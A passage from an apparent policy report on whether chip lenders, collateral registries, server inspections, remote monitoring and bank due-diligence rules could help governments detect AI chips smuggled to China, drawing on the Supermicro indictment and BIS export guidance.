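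Aircraft and space law both have rules for movable parts. Airlines often move engines between aircraft, and a creditor's claim on an engine stays tied to its serial number whichever aircraft it is on. The treaty does not allow separate claims on smaller components. The Cape Town rules for satellites and other space equipment, as Goode describes them, also link the numbers of connected items. A creditor that registers a claim on a transponder must give the number of the satellite that carries it, so a searcher who starts with either number can find the other.

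For chips, the registry could link each GPU to a server and each server to a rack. If a technician moved a GPU to another server, its serial number would stay the same and only the link would change. A replacement GPU would need a new entry. If 2 percent of a borrower's 100,000 GPUs failed each year, the borrower would have to report 2,000 replacements, or about 40 a week. Reporting them by hand would be tedious, but server management software can already read the serial numbers and could send the changes automatically.

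Small, replaceable parts therefore make registration less convenient but don't rule it out. Giving lenders a reason to join is harder. Aircraft creditors register because they could otherwise lose the aircraft to a rival. Chip lenders already get that protection by filing a financing statement, and many care more about the customer's credit than about the hardware.

Congress could create a federal chip registry and make registration there the only way to secure priority. Article 9 already allows for federal systems of this kind. A lender that left out the chips' serial numbers might then rank behind another creditor, or lose its claim on the chips if the borrower went bankrupt. This risk would give lenders a strong reason to file, so the government would not need inspectors to make them do so.

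A registry that lists chips by serial number would help an investigator who had already found a smuggled chip. The investigator could use the serial number to find the creditor, whose loan file should show who bought the chip and where it was supposed to go. The registry would not reveal that a chip had been moved, and it would have no entry for a chip bought with cash.

### Seven years of waiting for excavators

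An international chip registry would take much longer to create, judging by the treaty's extension to mining, farm and construction equipment. These machines resemble chips in some ways, since they are numerous, varied and often cheaper than aircraft. Governments opened the protocol for this equipment for signature in Pretoria in November 2019. It needs five ratifications and a working registry to enter into force, but by April 2026 only Paraguay had ratified it.

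UNIDROIT's *Implementation and status of the Protocol on Matters specific to Mining, Agricultural* (2026) describes the delay in detail. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body in Rome that works on private law, helps to administer the treaty. In March 2022, the commission preparing the registry asked for bids to run it and received four. It chose a preferred bidder in September 2023, and its team then spent about 50 hours negotiating a draft contract. After a law firm's review and more negotiations, the parties signed the contract on December 23, 2025, but the registry still had to be built.

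The registry did not have an operator until about six years and one month after the protocol opened for signature. If a neocloud had bought a GPU on the day the protocol opened and depreciated it over six years, the GPU would already have had a book value of zero.

The account shows how much work goes into a registry, though it does not give a price. PwC reviewed the bidder's finances with funding from an industry group, and the law firm DLA Piper gave its advice for free. UNIDROIT agreed to supervise the registry only if others covered its costs in full. The treaty also needs updating, because the protocol defines the equipment it covers by customs codes. A change to just one code may require a formal adjustment before January 2028. A treaty on AI chips would probably need changes more often, because a chip that is advanced now may be ordinary in a few years.

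Ratification is also moving slowly. UNIDROIT discussed the protocol with officials from 20 countries in the year to April 2026. European Union members can't ratify until the EU does, and the European Commission won't consider that until at least one member signs. The rail protocol took 17 years to enter into force. The aircraft rules took less than five, but a concentrated industry supported them and airlines stood to get cheaper loans.

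The AI chip industry is also concentrated, so a chip treaty might progress faster than the one for excavators. But borrowers would need to benefit from it, and countries that resent American export controls might refuse to join a registry that helps enforce them. A US federal registry wouldn't have to wait for other countries to ratify a treaty. It would work best for borrowers and lenders that care about priority in an American court, but a Singaporean bank lending to a Singaporean neocloud could keep filing under Singapore's rules.

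## How much AI compute lenders can see

Loan files and collateral registries can help a government track only the chips that somebody financed. There seems to be no published count of AI chips that carry a loan or lease, but data on who owns the chips and how the owners pay for them allow a rough estimate. At the end of 2025, creditors that a cooperating government could reach were probably financing about 7 percent of the world's AI computing power, though the true figure could plausibly be from 2 to 20 percent.

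### Who owns the chips

Most AI chips belong to hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest networks of data centers. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do as many operations per second.

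Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of these came from TPUs, which Google designs itself. Chinese companies had just over 5 percent of the world total, not counting smuggled chips.

That leaves about 24 percent for everyone else. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of this group but thinks neoclouds are probably the largest part. The others include xAI, projects backed by national governments, companies that buy chips for their own use, and research labs.

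Epoch informally assigns chips to the company that controls them. It warns that outside investors may own a share, as with some of xAI's data centers, or that the chips may be collateral for a loan. So a creditor could have a claim on some of the chips Epoch counts as Meta's or Oracle's.

### Cash, bonds and buildings

Hyperscalers have so far paid for most AI construction with cash from their businesses, according to *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Over the past year, first Oracle, then Meta and now Google have started turning to debt. Alvarez & Marsal's *Rise of the Neoscalers* (2026) reports that five hyperscalers planned more than $750 billion of capital spending for 2026, though this covers buildings and other equipment as well as chips.

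Hyperscalers can borrow more without borrowing against their chips, because companies with excellent credit can sell unsecured bonds. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares notes Amazon recently sold, which pay 0.75 percent, with SpaceX's chip lease, on which SpaceX pays about 8.28 percent. Amazon's rate is lower partly because its investors also get an option on its stock, but Amazon clearly has little need to pledge its servers. CoreWeave has also sold unsecured notes, at an effective 9 to 10 percent. Buyers of unsecured debt have no claim on particular servers, so they have no reason to ask for serial numbers.

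Other lenders finance the buildings and their power supply. For example, the data center company Core Scientific has drawn $925 million from a one-year loan, and Fermi, which is developing a power and data center campus, has borrowed against turbines. These lenders should know a site's address and how much electricity it can use, which limits how many chips can run there. But the chips often belong to a tenant, and the lender may never see a list of them.

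### How much debt is secured on chips

Six of CoreWeave's chip-backed loans, from one of $2.3 billion in 2023 to one of $4.3 billion in December 2026, total about $28 billion. The SpaceX lease is worth up to $43.6 billion in credit, excluding the 15 percent that SpaceX pays up front. The Colossus 2 financing would add most of another $20 billion, and smaller neoclouds have borrowed too. A reasonable guess for the total is around $100 billion.

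Creditors have agreed to provide this $100 billion since 2023, but much less is outstanding today. CoreWeave has repaid part of its older loans, and SpaceX's first leased chips should arrive in the first half of 2027, according to Faisal. Even the full amount is less than a seventh of what the five hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026 alone.

### Nvidia's $500 billion plan

Chip-backed finance could soon grow much larger. On August 10, 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. Gillespie (2026) reports that the deals will use computing equipment as collateral for new debt.

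The $500 billion is a target. IT-Online reports that the firms signed memorandums of understanding, which are usually not binding, and that they would raise the money "over time". Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026) found that banks and investors seemed to value the chips less than Nvidia does, so they may lend less against each chip than Nvidia hopes.

By early December, it was unclear whether any deal under the plan had closed. The best candidate is the SpaceX lease. Apollo, Goldman Sachs and BlackRock all helped finance it, according to *SpaceX turns to Apollo and Goldman Sachs for record Nvidia GPU financing* (Udinmwen, 2026). Cape Fear Advisors counts four of Nvidia's six partners in the lease group but notes that SpaceX's filings don't make clear whether the lease belongs to the plan. If it does, the plan has reached about 9 percent of its target.

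Some smaller projects were still waiting for money. In Indonesia, banks underwrote a $3.1 billion loan to a company called ZanKore in September but missed their October target for selling it to other lenders. The loan depends on a promise from Nvidia to pay for unsold capacity, and the two sides had not finished the terms.

### A forecast of $7 trillion

Nishball and colleagues expect AI debt to grow from hundreds of billions of dollars in 2024 and 2025 to about $7.1 trillion by 2029. This would make it the second-largest market for asset-backed debt in the United States, after mortgages. The forecast includes borrowing for data centers as well as chips, by hyperscalers as well as neoclouds. They assume companies will spend about $11.1 trillion on AI equipment and buildings from 2024 to 2029 and borrow most of the money.

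That second assumption is strong. Lenders currently advance 70 to 80 percent of the value of GPUs. If they advanced the same share for everything else, $7.1 trillion of debt would correspond to between $8.9 trillion and $10.1 trillion of equipment and buildings, or 80 to 91 percent of all forecast spending. For that to happen, hyperscalers would have to stop paying cash for most of their chips.

SemiAnalysis itself lists several obstacles. Most lenders still want a five-year contract with a hyperscaler, or a hyperscaler's guarantee, and even hyperscalers can guarantee only so much debt. Nvidia has begun guaranteeing some neoclouds a minimum income to get around this. Lenders also lack good data on what used GPUs will be worth. SemiAnalysis sells such data, along with advice to lenders, so it has a commercial interest in a large and complicated debt market.

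If the forecast is right, lenders could see far more chips than they do now. If a third of the debt, or about $2.4 trillion, were secured on chips, and the loans were 75 percent of the equipment's value, they would finance $3.2 trillion of equipment. That is more than a quarter of the $11.1 trillion of AI spending in the forecast. Nvidia's plan alone would not reach that share, since $500 billion is less than 5 percent of the spending.

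### Estimating the visible share

The share of computing power that lenders could help a government see is

*V* = Σ *sᵢ* × *fᵢ* × *cᵢ*

For each owner *i*, *s* is its share of the world's AI computing power, *f* is the fraction of its chips that creditors financed with a claim on the chips, and *c* is the fraction of those chips whose creditors answer to a cooperating government. For each owner, *s*, *f* and *c* are multiplied together, and the products are added up. The shares of computing power in the table come from Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. The other two inputs are assumptions, with a plausible range in brackets.

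| Owner | Share of computing power | Financed on chips (assumed) | Creditors who answer (assumed) | Visible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 71% | 2% (0–10%) | 100% | 1.4% |
| xAI | 3% | 50% (25–100%) | 100% | 1.5% |
| Neoclouds and others | 18% | 30% (15–60%) | 80% (60–90%) | 4.3% |
| Chinese companies | 5% | Unknown | 0% | 0% |
| Holders of smuggled chips in China | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
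| **Total** | **100%** | | | **7.2%** |

The total is 2.4 percent with every assumption at the low end of its range and 19.8 percent with every assumption at the high end. The table subtracts smuggled chips from the 24 percent that belongs to neither hyperscalers nor Chinese companies, because sales figures would normally record those chips under their first buyer.

Some evidence supports the 30 percent figure for neoclouds. In Epoch's smuggling data, one of Nvidia's newer chips counts as roughly two and a half H100s, so at $50,000 per GPU, an H100-equivalent costs about $20,000. Neoclouds and the other owners in that row had about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, worth $72 billion at that price. CoreWeave's first two large loans totaled $9.8 billion, enough to finance about $13 billion of equipment, or 18 percent of the group's chips. Other loans would raise this figure, but probably not past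 60 percent, because many companies and laboratories buy chips without a loan of this kind.

The estimate is sensitive to the share of hyperscalers' chips that creditors finance. If that share were 10 percent instead of 2 percent, the total would rise from 7 to 13 percent. The chips that smugglers can buy are mainly Nvidia's, because Google has kept its TPUs mostly for its own data centers. Hyperscalers account for a smaller share of Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI attributes a little over 55 percent of Nvidia's recent data center revenue to the five hyperscalers. With that share in place of 71 percent, lenders could see about 10 percent of Nvidia's chips.

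These figures will soon be out of date because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At $20,000 per H100-equivalent, the SpaceX lease could add about 2.6 million H100-equivalents, an eighth of the total that existed at the end of 2025. But hyperscalers are also buying quickly, so the share lenders can see will grow more slowly than the lease alone would suggest.

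### Where smuggled chips come from

Even if lenders can see only a small share of AI chips, that might be enough if the share included the chips most likely to go missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and about a third of China's.

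Epoch made the estimate in two ways. For the first, it added up allegations from indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered this total to account for false claims and chips that never reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by how much each one sells, which gave about 700,000. The results are fairly close, but both depend heavily on guesses. Epoch thinks investigators and journalists may have found anywhere from 10 to 80 percent of the smuggling.

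Other evidence suggests a large smuggling trade. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, compared with Epoch's estimate of 169,000. Customs data suggest that Malaysia is one route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

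### Would a smuggler take out a loan?

Most of these chips were probably never financed by a Western lender. A front company that plans to ship its servers to China has no long-term customer to satisfy a lender, and it doesn't need five years of credit. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the original price, so a smuggler can recover its money as soon as the buyer pays, or ask for payment in advance.

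The known cases mostly fit this. Epoch's list includes a college student with six chips, a Shenzhen merchant with 60 and brokers who handled a few thousand. The largest case, in which prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of sending servers through a front company, accounts for half of the alleged total. According to the indictment, the front company could not have stored or used all the servers it bought. A lender's inspector might well have noticed that, but the purchases did not require a loan.

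Megaspeed, the Singapore company that officials suspect of selling access to Chinese customers, is the most important possible exception, with about two-fifths of the computing power in Epoch's list. It imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites, which leaves about 50,000 unexplained. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, values the company's imports at $4.6 billion. Megaspeed rents out computing power, much like the neoclouds that borrow against chips. If a lender had financed those GPUs and kept a list of their serial numbers, it would have had a good chance of finding the gap.

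A financed neocloud could also turn to smuggling later. If it bought $100 million of GPUs with a $70 million loan and $30 million of its own money, then secretly sold them for $150 million, it could repay the loan and keep $80 million, a profit of $50 million. Its lender would lose nothing and might be pleased to get the money back early. An early repayment followed by no new purchases could therefore be worth reporting, although most borrowers who repay early are refinancing.

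### Finding the honest buyers

Lenders would mainly help a government confirm where honest companies keep their chips. That has some value, because officials could then spend more time on everyone else. But the government would account for ten times as much computing power by asking the five hyperscalers for their inventories as by asking every chip lender. Even after doing both, it would know little about most of the chips outside those five companies, where smugglers are most likely to be.

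A missing lender might be a useful warning sign. If a new company orders $200 million of servers with no loan, no known customer and no data center, officials should ask where the money came from. But they would also question some honest buyers that don't need to borrow. Nishball and colleagues report that demand for GPUs is so strong that some neoclouds can make customers pay for a whole contract in advance, which may cover the full cost of the servers.

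Lenders may know more about remote access to chips than about smuggling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, most of them either Chinese-made or in other countries and rented over the internet. The rented chips stay in a data center and earn money for years, as a lender would want, so some could well be collateral for Western loans.

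## Whether inspections and remote monitoring would reveal missing chips

Suppose a lender has financed 10,000 servers and holds a list of their serial numbers. If the borrower sent 500 of them to China, the lender might not find out for a long time, because most of its information comes from the borrower and a visitor can mistake a fake server for a real one. US prosecutors allege that smugglers used thousands of fakes in the Supermicro case. Switching on a small random sample of the machines would help lenders more than visiting more often.

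### How lenders check equipment

Before paying, a lender compares purchase orders with invoices and delivery records. Later, an officer of the borrowing company may regularly sign certificates confirming that the equipment is still in place. Signing a false certificate can be fraud, but that will do little to deter a borrower that has already decided to smuggle.

Some lenders also send an examiner. Jung and Tanber (2025), who work for the examination firm Hilco Diligence Services, say examiners repeatedly question the borrower's staff, check the answers and revise their conclusions. Examiners also see customer lists, supplier relationships and profit margins. They could therefore notice, without counting the machines, that a company owns far more servers than it has customers for.

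If the examiner or a technical adviser counts machines, it is best to check the lender's list against the floor and the floor against the list. Looking for machines by the serial numbers on the list shows whether any are missing. The reverse check, picking machines on the floor and looking for them on the list, shows whether the borrower has brought in somebody else's servers for the day. CoreWeave's May 2026 agreement lets the agent's visitors look at the equipment, but it might not let them run tests on it.

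An outside data center can also confirm that it has a borrower's chips. *GPU Financing for Data Centers*, a guide from a company that lends against GPUs, describes loans in which the data center does this by issuing an electronic warehouse receipt, and the lender then advances up to 80 percent of the chips' value. Such a receipt is better evidence than the borrower's word, provided the data center is independent of the borrower and has checked what is inside the servers.

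### Data from the servers

Software companies have started selling lenders a more direct view of the servers they finance. Hydra Host's *Asset Visibility for GPU Financing* (2026) describes a lender whose only information about more than $100 million of servers is a spreadsheet the operator emailed the previous month. Hydra Host sells a replacement for the spreadsheet, so it has an interest in making current practice sound bad.

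Hydra Host's Lender Dashboard was in private beta testing in April 2026. It collects data from the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer inside each server that operators use to monitor and restart the machine. According to Hydra Host, the lender can see each server's serial number, connection status and health test results, and whether a customer is renting it and at what price. The data updates every hour.

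The main benefit of hourly data would be speed. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million of Supermicro's servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. A lender that received a report 30 days after each quarter, as CoreWeave's lenders do, might have waited until July 30 for figures covering those weeks. With hourly data, it could have seen within a day that servers had disconnected, or that new ones had not come online on schedule.

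It is less clear how hard the system would be to fool. Hydra Host does not explain how it confirms that a serial number is genuine, and someone with full control of a server might be able to change the number the server reports. The company doesn't claim to verify location. A server in China could stay connected over the internet, and only something like a delay-based location test would reveal its location. The dashboard also covers only servers on Hydra Host's platform.

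Broken hardware would cause many false alarms. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, estimates that about 9 percent of data center GPUs fail each year, based on figures from Meta. That is about 50 failures a day in a cluster of 200,000. A thief who took ten GPUs a day would be easy to overlook, but after a year the stolen GPUs would be worth about $180 million, at $50,000 each. The software would need to record how long each GPU had gone without reporting, and the borrower should have to produce the failed GPUs or show that it had returned them to the manufacturer.

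Repair requests could also help reveal missing chips. At that rate, a borrower that runs 10,000 GPUs should have roughly 900 failures a year. Some would need only a restart, but if the borrower never asked for a repair or replacement, the lender would have good reason to visit.

The value of a cluster depends on how well its chips are working, and McNulty argues that the people pricing the debt can't see this. Her concern is commercial, but if lenders started paying for such data to protect their money, a government could ask for some of it without building the whole system itself.

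### The Supermicro case

Supermicro is a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, along with Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the three directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. A logistics company then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

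Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew, and they put shipments on hold and began audits, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data center space. CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* reports that the buyer was Supermicro's eleventh most profitable customer in the fourth fiscal quarter of 2024, when it brought in about $99.7 million.

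Supermicro audited the buyer in August 2025. The compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China and that the defendants had put non-working replicas in their place.

The Commerce Department inspected in December 2025. To prepare, Sun and another broker allegedly put serial number stickers on some of the same replicas, and surveillance cameras recorded them doing it. Prosecutors say Sun then answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. The U.S. Department of Justice describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection, so it may not have worked. But an inspector who only compared the stickers with a list could easily have found that everything matched.

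A lender would probably not have caught the scheme from documents, since a false lease might have fooled it unless it called the landlord. But it would have had good reason to object to the warehouse, because boxed servers earn no rental income. The lender's inspector would also have had less reason to be lenient than a company that profited from every sale.

As of December 2026, only Sun had pleaded guilty. On October 8, he admitted to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). A judge is due to sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reported that his trial had moved to March 2027, though EconoTimes later gave his court date as May 3.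 Chang had not appeared in court by October (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Supermicro is not a defendant, and a board-led investigation found no evidence that current senior managers knew about the scheme.

On December 8, prosecutors announced a new indictment that also charges Shuwei "Sam" Shao. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), the defendants diverted technology to China partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Megaspeed is the Singapore company where Nvidia's checks left about 50,000 GPUs unexplained.

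### How many servers to check

Random checks work less well when the inspector can mistake a fake for a real server. If a share *m* of the servers is missing and the inspector checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one problem is about

1 − (1 − *mr*)*ⁿ*

Here *r* is the chance that the inspector recognizes a fake when checking one. If the borrower has left an empty space in the rack instead of a fake, *r* is 1.

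Suppose 5 percent of the servers are missing and the borrower has replaced them with replicas. If the inspector can recognize every replica, 59 checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If the inspector recognizes only one replica in ten, each check has a 0.5 percent chance of finding one, and the chance that 59 checks find any falls to 26 percent. The inspector would need 598 checks to raise it to 95 percent again.

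The table shows the chance that 59 random checks reveal at least one missing server.

| Share of servers missing | Inspector recognizes every fake | Recognizes half | Recognizes one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 26% | 6% |
| 5% | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 20% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 70% |

Extra checks would probably help less than the formula implies, because it applies only if the checks are independent. The replicas at one site are likely to look the same, so an inspector who accepts the first one may accept them all. If only one inspector in ten can tell a replica from a real server, a randomly chosen inspector will catch the fraud at most 10 percent of the time, however many servers that person looks at.

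The August 2025 audit fits this pattern. If everything the auditors saw was a replica and they had an independent one-in-ten chance of recognizing each one, they would have had a 99.8 percent chance of catching at least one within the first 59, and they counted 2,107. They may all have made the same mistake or, given the allegation about a friendly auditor, somebody may not have wanted to find anything.

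In some cases, the missing share is so large that checking a tiny sample would be enough to reveal it. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, allege that 74 of 130 servers in one case went to China. If so, an inspector who checked four of the 130 at random would have had about a 97 percent chance of picking at least one of the 74. The inspector could have done this in a morning with a reliable test, but even a second visit might have failed without one.

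A review of documents can also miss fraud because the sample is too small. In 2024 a Supermicro board member reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence of diversion. Gerut notes that the alleged scheme was already under way by then, judging by the dates in the court records. If 5 percent of the company's export transactions had been false, a random sample of 11 would have missed all of them 57 percent of the time, even if the reviewer would have recognized any false transaction in the sample.

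### Servers pledged to two lenders

A server can be in the right place and working but worth nothing to a lender if the borrower has also pledged it to someone with a better claim. The bankruptcies of two American companies in September 2025 showed that large lenders can miss this kind of problem.

Tricolor sold used cars on credit and borrowed against its customers' loans. Federal prosecutors alleged in December 2025 that it had pledged some of the same loans to more than one lender. They said that by August 2025 it had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral but had only about $1.4 billion. JPMorgan Chase, an experienced lender, wrote off about $170 million. Advisers to First Brands, a car-parts maker, told the bankruptcy court they were investigating whether the company had sold the same customer invoices more than once.

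Neither case involved chips, and car loans and invoices are probably easier to pledge twice because they are only records, whereas a lender can visit a rack of servers. But a visit would not reveal a second loan. If a borrower pledged the same 10,000 servers to two lenders, each could test 59 of them and find every one present and working. If the lenders then compared their samples, they would have only about a 30 percent chance of finding a server in both.

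The lenders would need to compare their full lists, which they could do with the secret matching method for serial numbers. They would also need accurate lists, since a borrower could hide that the same rack is on more than one list by giving each lender different serial numbers for it. The lenders could prevent this by getting the numbers from the manufacturer.

Double pledging matters to an export agency too. If one lender's servers had gone to China, a borrower with two lenders could hide the loss by showing the other lender's servers to the first lender's inspector. The inspector would have to read the serial numbers on the machines themselves to notice the substitution.

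### Switching the machines on

In a better test, the inspector would choose serial numbers from the manufacturer's list on the day of the visit and ask to see those servers running. They would then connect to each server, read its serial number and those of its GPUs electronically, and run a short calculation that only the right GPU model could finish in time. GPUs with a built-in secret key could also sign a random number, and that signature is much harder to fake than a serial number.

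At ten minutes per server, 59 checks would take one person about ten hours, so two people could finish in a day. A replica would fail immediately because it has no working electronics. A real server with missing GPUs would also fail, as would an older model with a new label. Labels are easy to change. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in a separate Houston case allege that a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with labels for a nonexistent brand.

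Honest borrowers would also sometimes fail the test. If 9 percent of GPUs fail each year and each repair takes a week, about one in 70 eight-GPU servers has a dead GPU at any given time. A sample of 59 servers would have a better than even chance of including at least one of them. The inspector should look for the dead GPU and check its serial number before reporting it missing.

Equipment in storage is harder to test because many of the newest racks need liquid cooling and far more power than an ordinary warehouse can provide. The inspector could open some of the boxes and examine the parts, but this would be slow and easier to fool than a test of running servers. A lender could instead refuse to pay for servers until they were running, or set a deadline for switching them on. Either rule would have caused problems for a buyer like the one in the Supermicro case.

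Even a perfect inspection shows only where the servers were that day, and the borrower could ship them abroad the following week. Remote monitoring would help between visits, especially if it included a location test, and the visits would help catch a borrower that had tampered with the monitoring software. A lender that could afford only one visit a year would do better to make it a surprise and spend the rest of its budget on monitoring.

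Someone also has to act on the results. Supermicro's compliance staff had stopped shipments, and the indictment, quoted by CRN, alleges that the defendants pressured some of them to release servers. This is another reason to have one auditor report to both the lender and the export agency, which would make it much harder for a salesperson or a loan officer to suppress the results.

A server can also pass all of these tests while a company in Beijing rents it over the internet. The data that Hydra Host offers lenders would show that the server was rented and at what price, but not who was renting it.

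## Whether banks' customer checks reach the users of the chips

Banks might know who is renting the chips, since they usually read the contracts whose revenue will repay the loan. But US law generally requires a bank to identify only the borrower, and the chips' user may be several companies removed from the borrower. Lenders have become nervous when a proposed deal named a Chinese user. Even so, two large American banks joined a loan to a data center company that was doing business with Megaspeed.

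### From the lender to the end user

Suppose a Malaysian neocloud sets up a special-purpose company, which borrows from an American bank to buy 2,000 H100s. The neocloud rents the chips to an AI company in Singapore, which sells access to a software developer in Hangzhou, China. The table shows who has to check each company under US rules.

| Company | Who has to check it | What the check may miss |
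|---|---|---|
| Special-purpose company | The bank, which must identify the people who own or control it | Owners with small stakes |
| Malaysian neocloud | The bank, as the borrower's owner, and the chip seller, before exporting | Customers the neocloud does not mention |
| Singapore AI company | The data center, under the November 2026 rule | Hidden Chinese owners |
| Hangzhou developer | The data center, since the rule also covers indirect access | The developer's name, if the Singapore company keeps it secret |

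The bank has no duty to identify anyone beyond the neocloud, which is two companies away from the developer. A careful bank would also study the Singapore company, whose rent repays the loan. CoreWeave's lenders took a similar step when they collected its customer contracts. But the bank would be checking whether the Singapore company can pay, and may never ask who its users are.

### Banks and private credit funds

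The Treasury's customer due diligence rule, in force since 2018, requires US banks to identify each person who owns at least 25 percent of a corporate borrower. Banks must also identify one person who controls the company, such as its chief executive, and watch for suspicious activity during the relationship.

This ownership test doesn't show whether the export rules apply. If five investors in Beijing each own 20 percent of a neocloud, none reaches the 25 percent threshold. The November 2026 rule on remote access is based on headquarters rather than a percentage of ownership. Most banks would probably ask for a full ownership chart before making a large loan, but the Treasury's rule doesn't require them to trace a company's headquarters.

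Private credit funds, which lend money from investors such as insurers and pension funds, have fewer duties than banks. The Treasury's anti-money-laundering rules cover some "loan or finance companies", but only in residential mortgages. In 2024 its financial crimes bureau, FinCEN, adopted a rule requiring many investment advisers, including managers of private credit funds, to set up anti-money-laundering programs and report suspicious activity from January 2026. FinCEN later postponed the start to January 2028 and said it would reconsider the rule. Even that rule would do little to identify borrowers, because an adviser's customer is normally the fund it manages.

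Many private credit funds run the same customer checks as banks because their investors expect it, and US sanctions apply to both. But a government that relied on banks' legal duties would miss some of the largest chip lenders, including the investment firms that led CoreWeave's first big loan.

### What counts as knowledge under General Prohibition 10

General Prohibition 10 bans banks and funds from knowingly financing export violations, whether past or planned. According to BIS's October 2024 guidance to financial institutions, officials can infer knowledge when a lender consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them.

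Consider three versions of the Malaysian loan:

- The neocloud emails the bank a plan to ship the servers to Shenzhen without a license. The bank plainly knows about the violation.
- The neocloud refuses to name its largest customer, and the bank lends anyway. Officials could argue that the bank chose not to find out.
- The neocloud names the Singapore company and certifies that it has no Chinese users. The bank finds nothing suspicious, and the certificate turns out to be false. The bank probably did not know.

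The third bank is fairly safe because BIS says lenders can generally rely on what customers tell them unless they have reason to doubt it. The rule therefore pushes lenders to ask about users but doesn't require them to trace every user themselves.

BIS mostly advises lenders to check new customers' names against government lists such as the Entity List, which covers foreign parties that need a license to receive some or all US-controlled goods. If a listed customer trades in controlled goods, the lender should ask it to certify that it has adequate export controls. BIS also suggests checking customers' customers where appropriate, but mainly against lists of companies that have shipped sensitive goods to Russia.

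During the relationship, the lender should regularly recheck the lists and review past transactions for warning signs. BIS recommends real-time screening only for cross-border payments and other transactions likely to involve exports, and only against certain lists.

Licenses are harder to check than names. BIS does not confirm to third parties that a license exists, so a lender has to get a copy from the borrower. A lender that has the application number can follow the application's progress on a government website.

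All of this is advice, but ignoring it is risky because BIS may treat an unresolved warning sign as knowledge in later dealings with the same companies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *New BIS Guidance Continues Trend of Enhanced EAR Compliance Expectations* (2024). Few financial institutions had invested in more than rudimentary export compliance, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Bankers Worldwide* (2024).

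### Warning signs for chip deals

A bank that follows the 2024 guidance could miss an unlisted neocloud with Chinese users, because that guidance doesn't specifically address AI chips. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) fills some of that gap with 11 warning signs and seven checks. BIS wrote it in May 2025, mainly for companies that sell or export chips.

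Lenders could answer several of the questions from documents they already have. They could check whether a customer's company was formed after October 2022, when the chip controls began, and whether the data center has enough power, cooling and space for the servers. CoreWeave's lenders required the data hall to have power before they paid, and the buyer in the Supermicro case allegedly needed false leases to hide its lack of space.

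The most relevant warning sign for remote access is a cloud provider that can't affirm that its users are not headquartered in China. BIS also suggests that sellers get the provider's written promise not to let companies headquartered there use the chips to train AI models, and to pass US export requirements on to its own customers. In the Malaysian example, the neocloud would have to put those requirements in its contract with the Singapore company. A lender could make that contract term a condition of the loan.

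These promises are only as reliable as the company making them, so the guidance recommends site visits or independent auditors to check a data center's claims. An auditor can count servers and measure the power supply fairly easily. Finding out who is using the servers would require customer records and perhaps network logs, and lenders' inspectors don't normally ask for those.

Further guidance from BIS (2026) at the end of May confirmed that exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or Macau. It temporarily let genuine data center operators keep using the chips they already had. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) advises exporters to trace ownership up to the ultimate parent, which requires much more than checking names against a list.

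### PaleBlueDot's stalled loan

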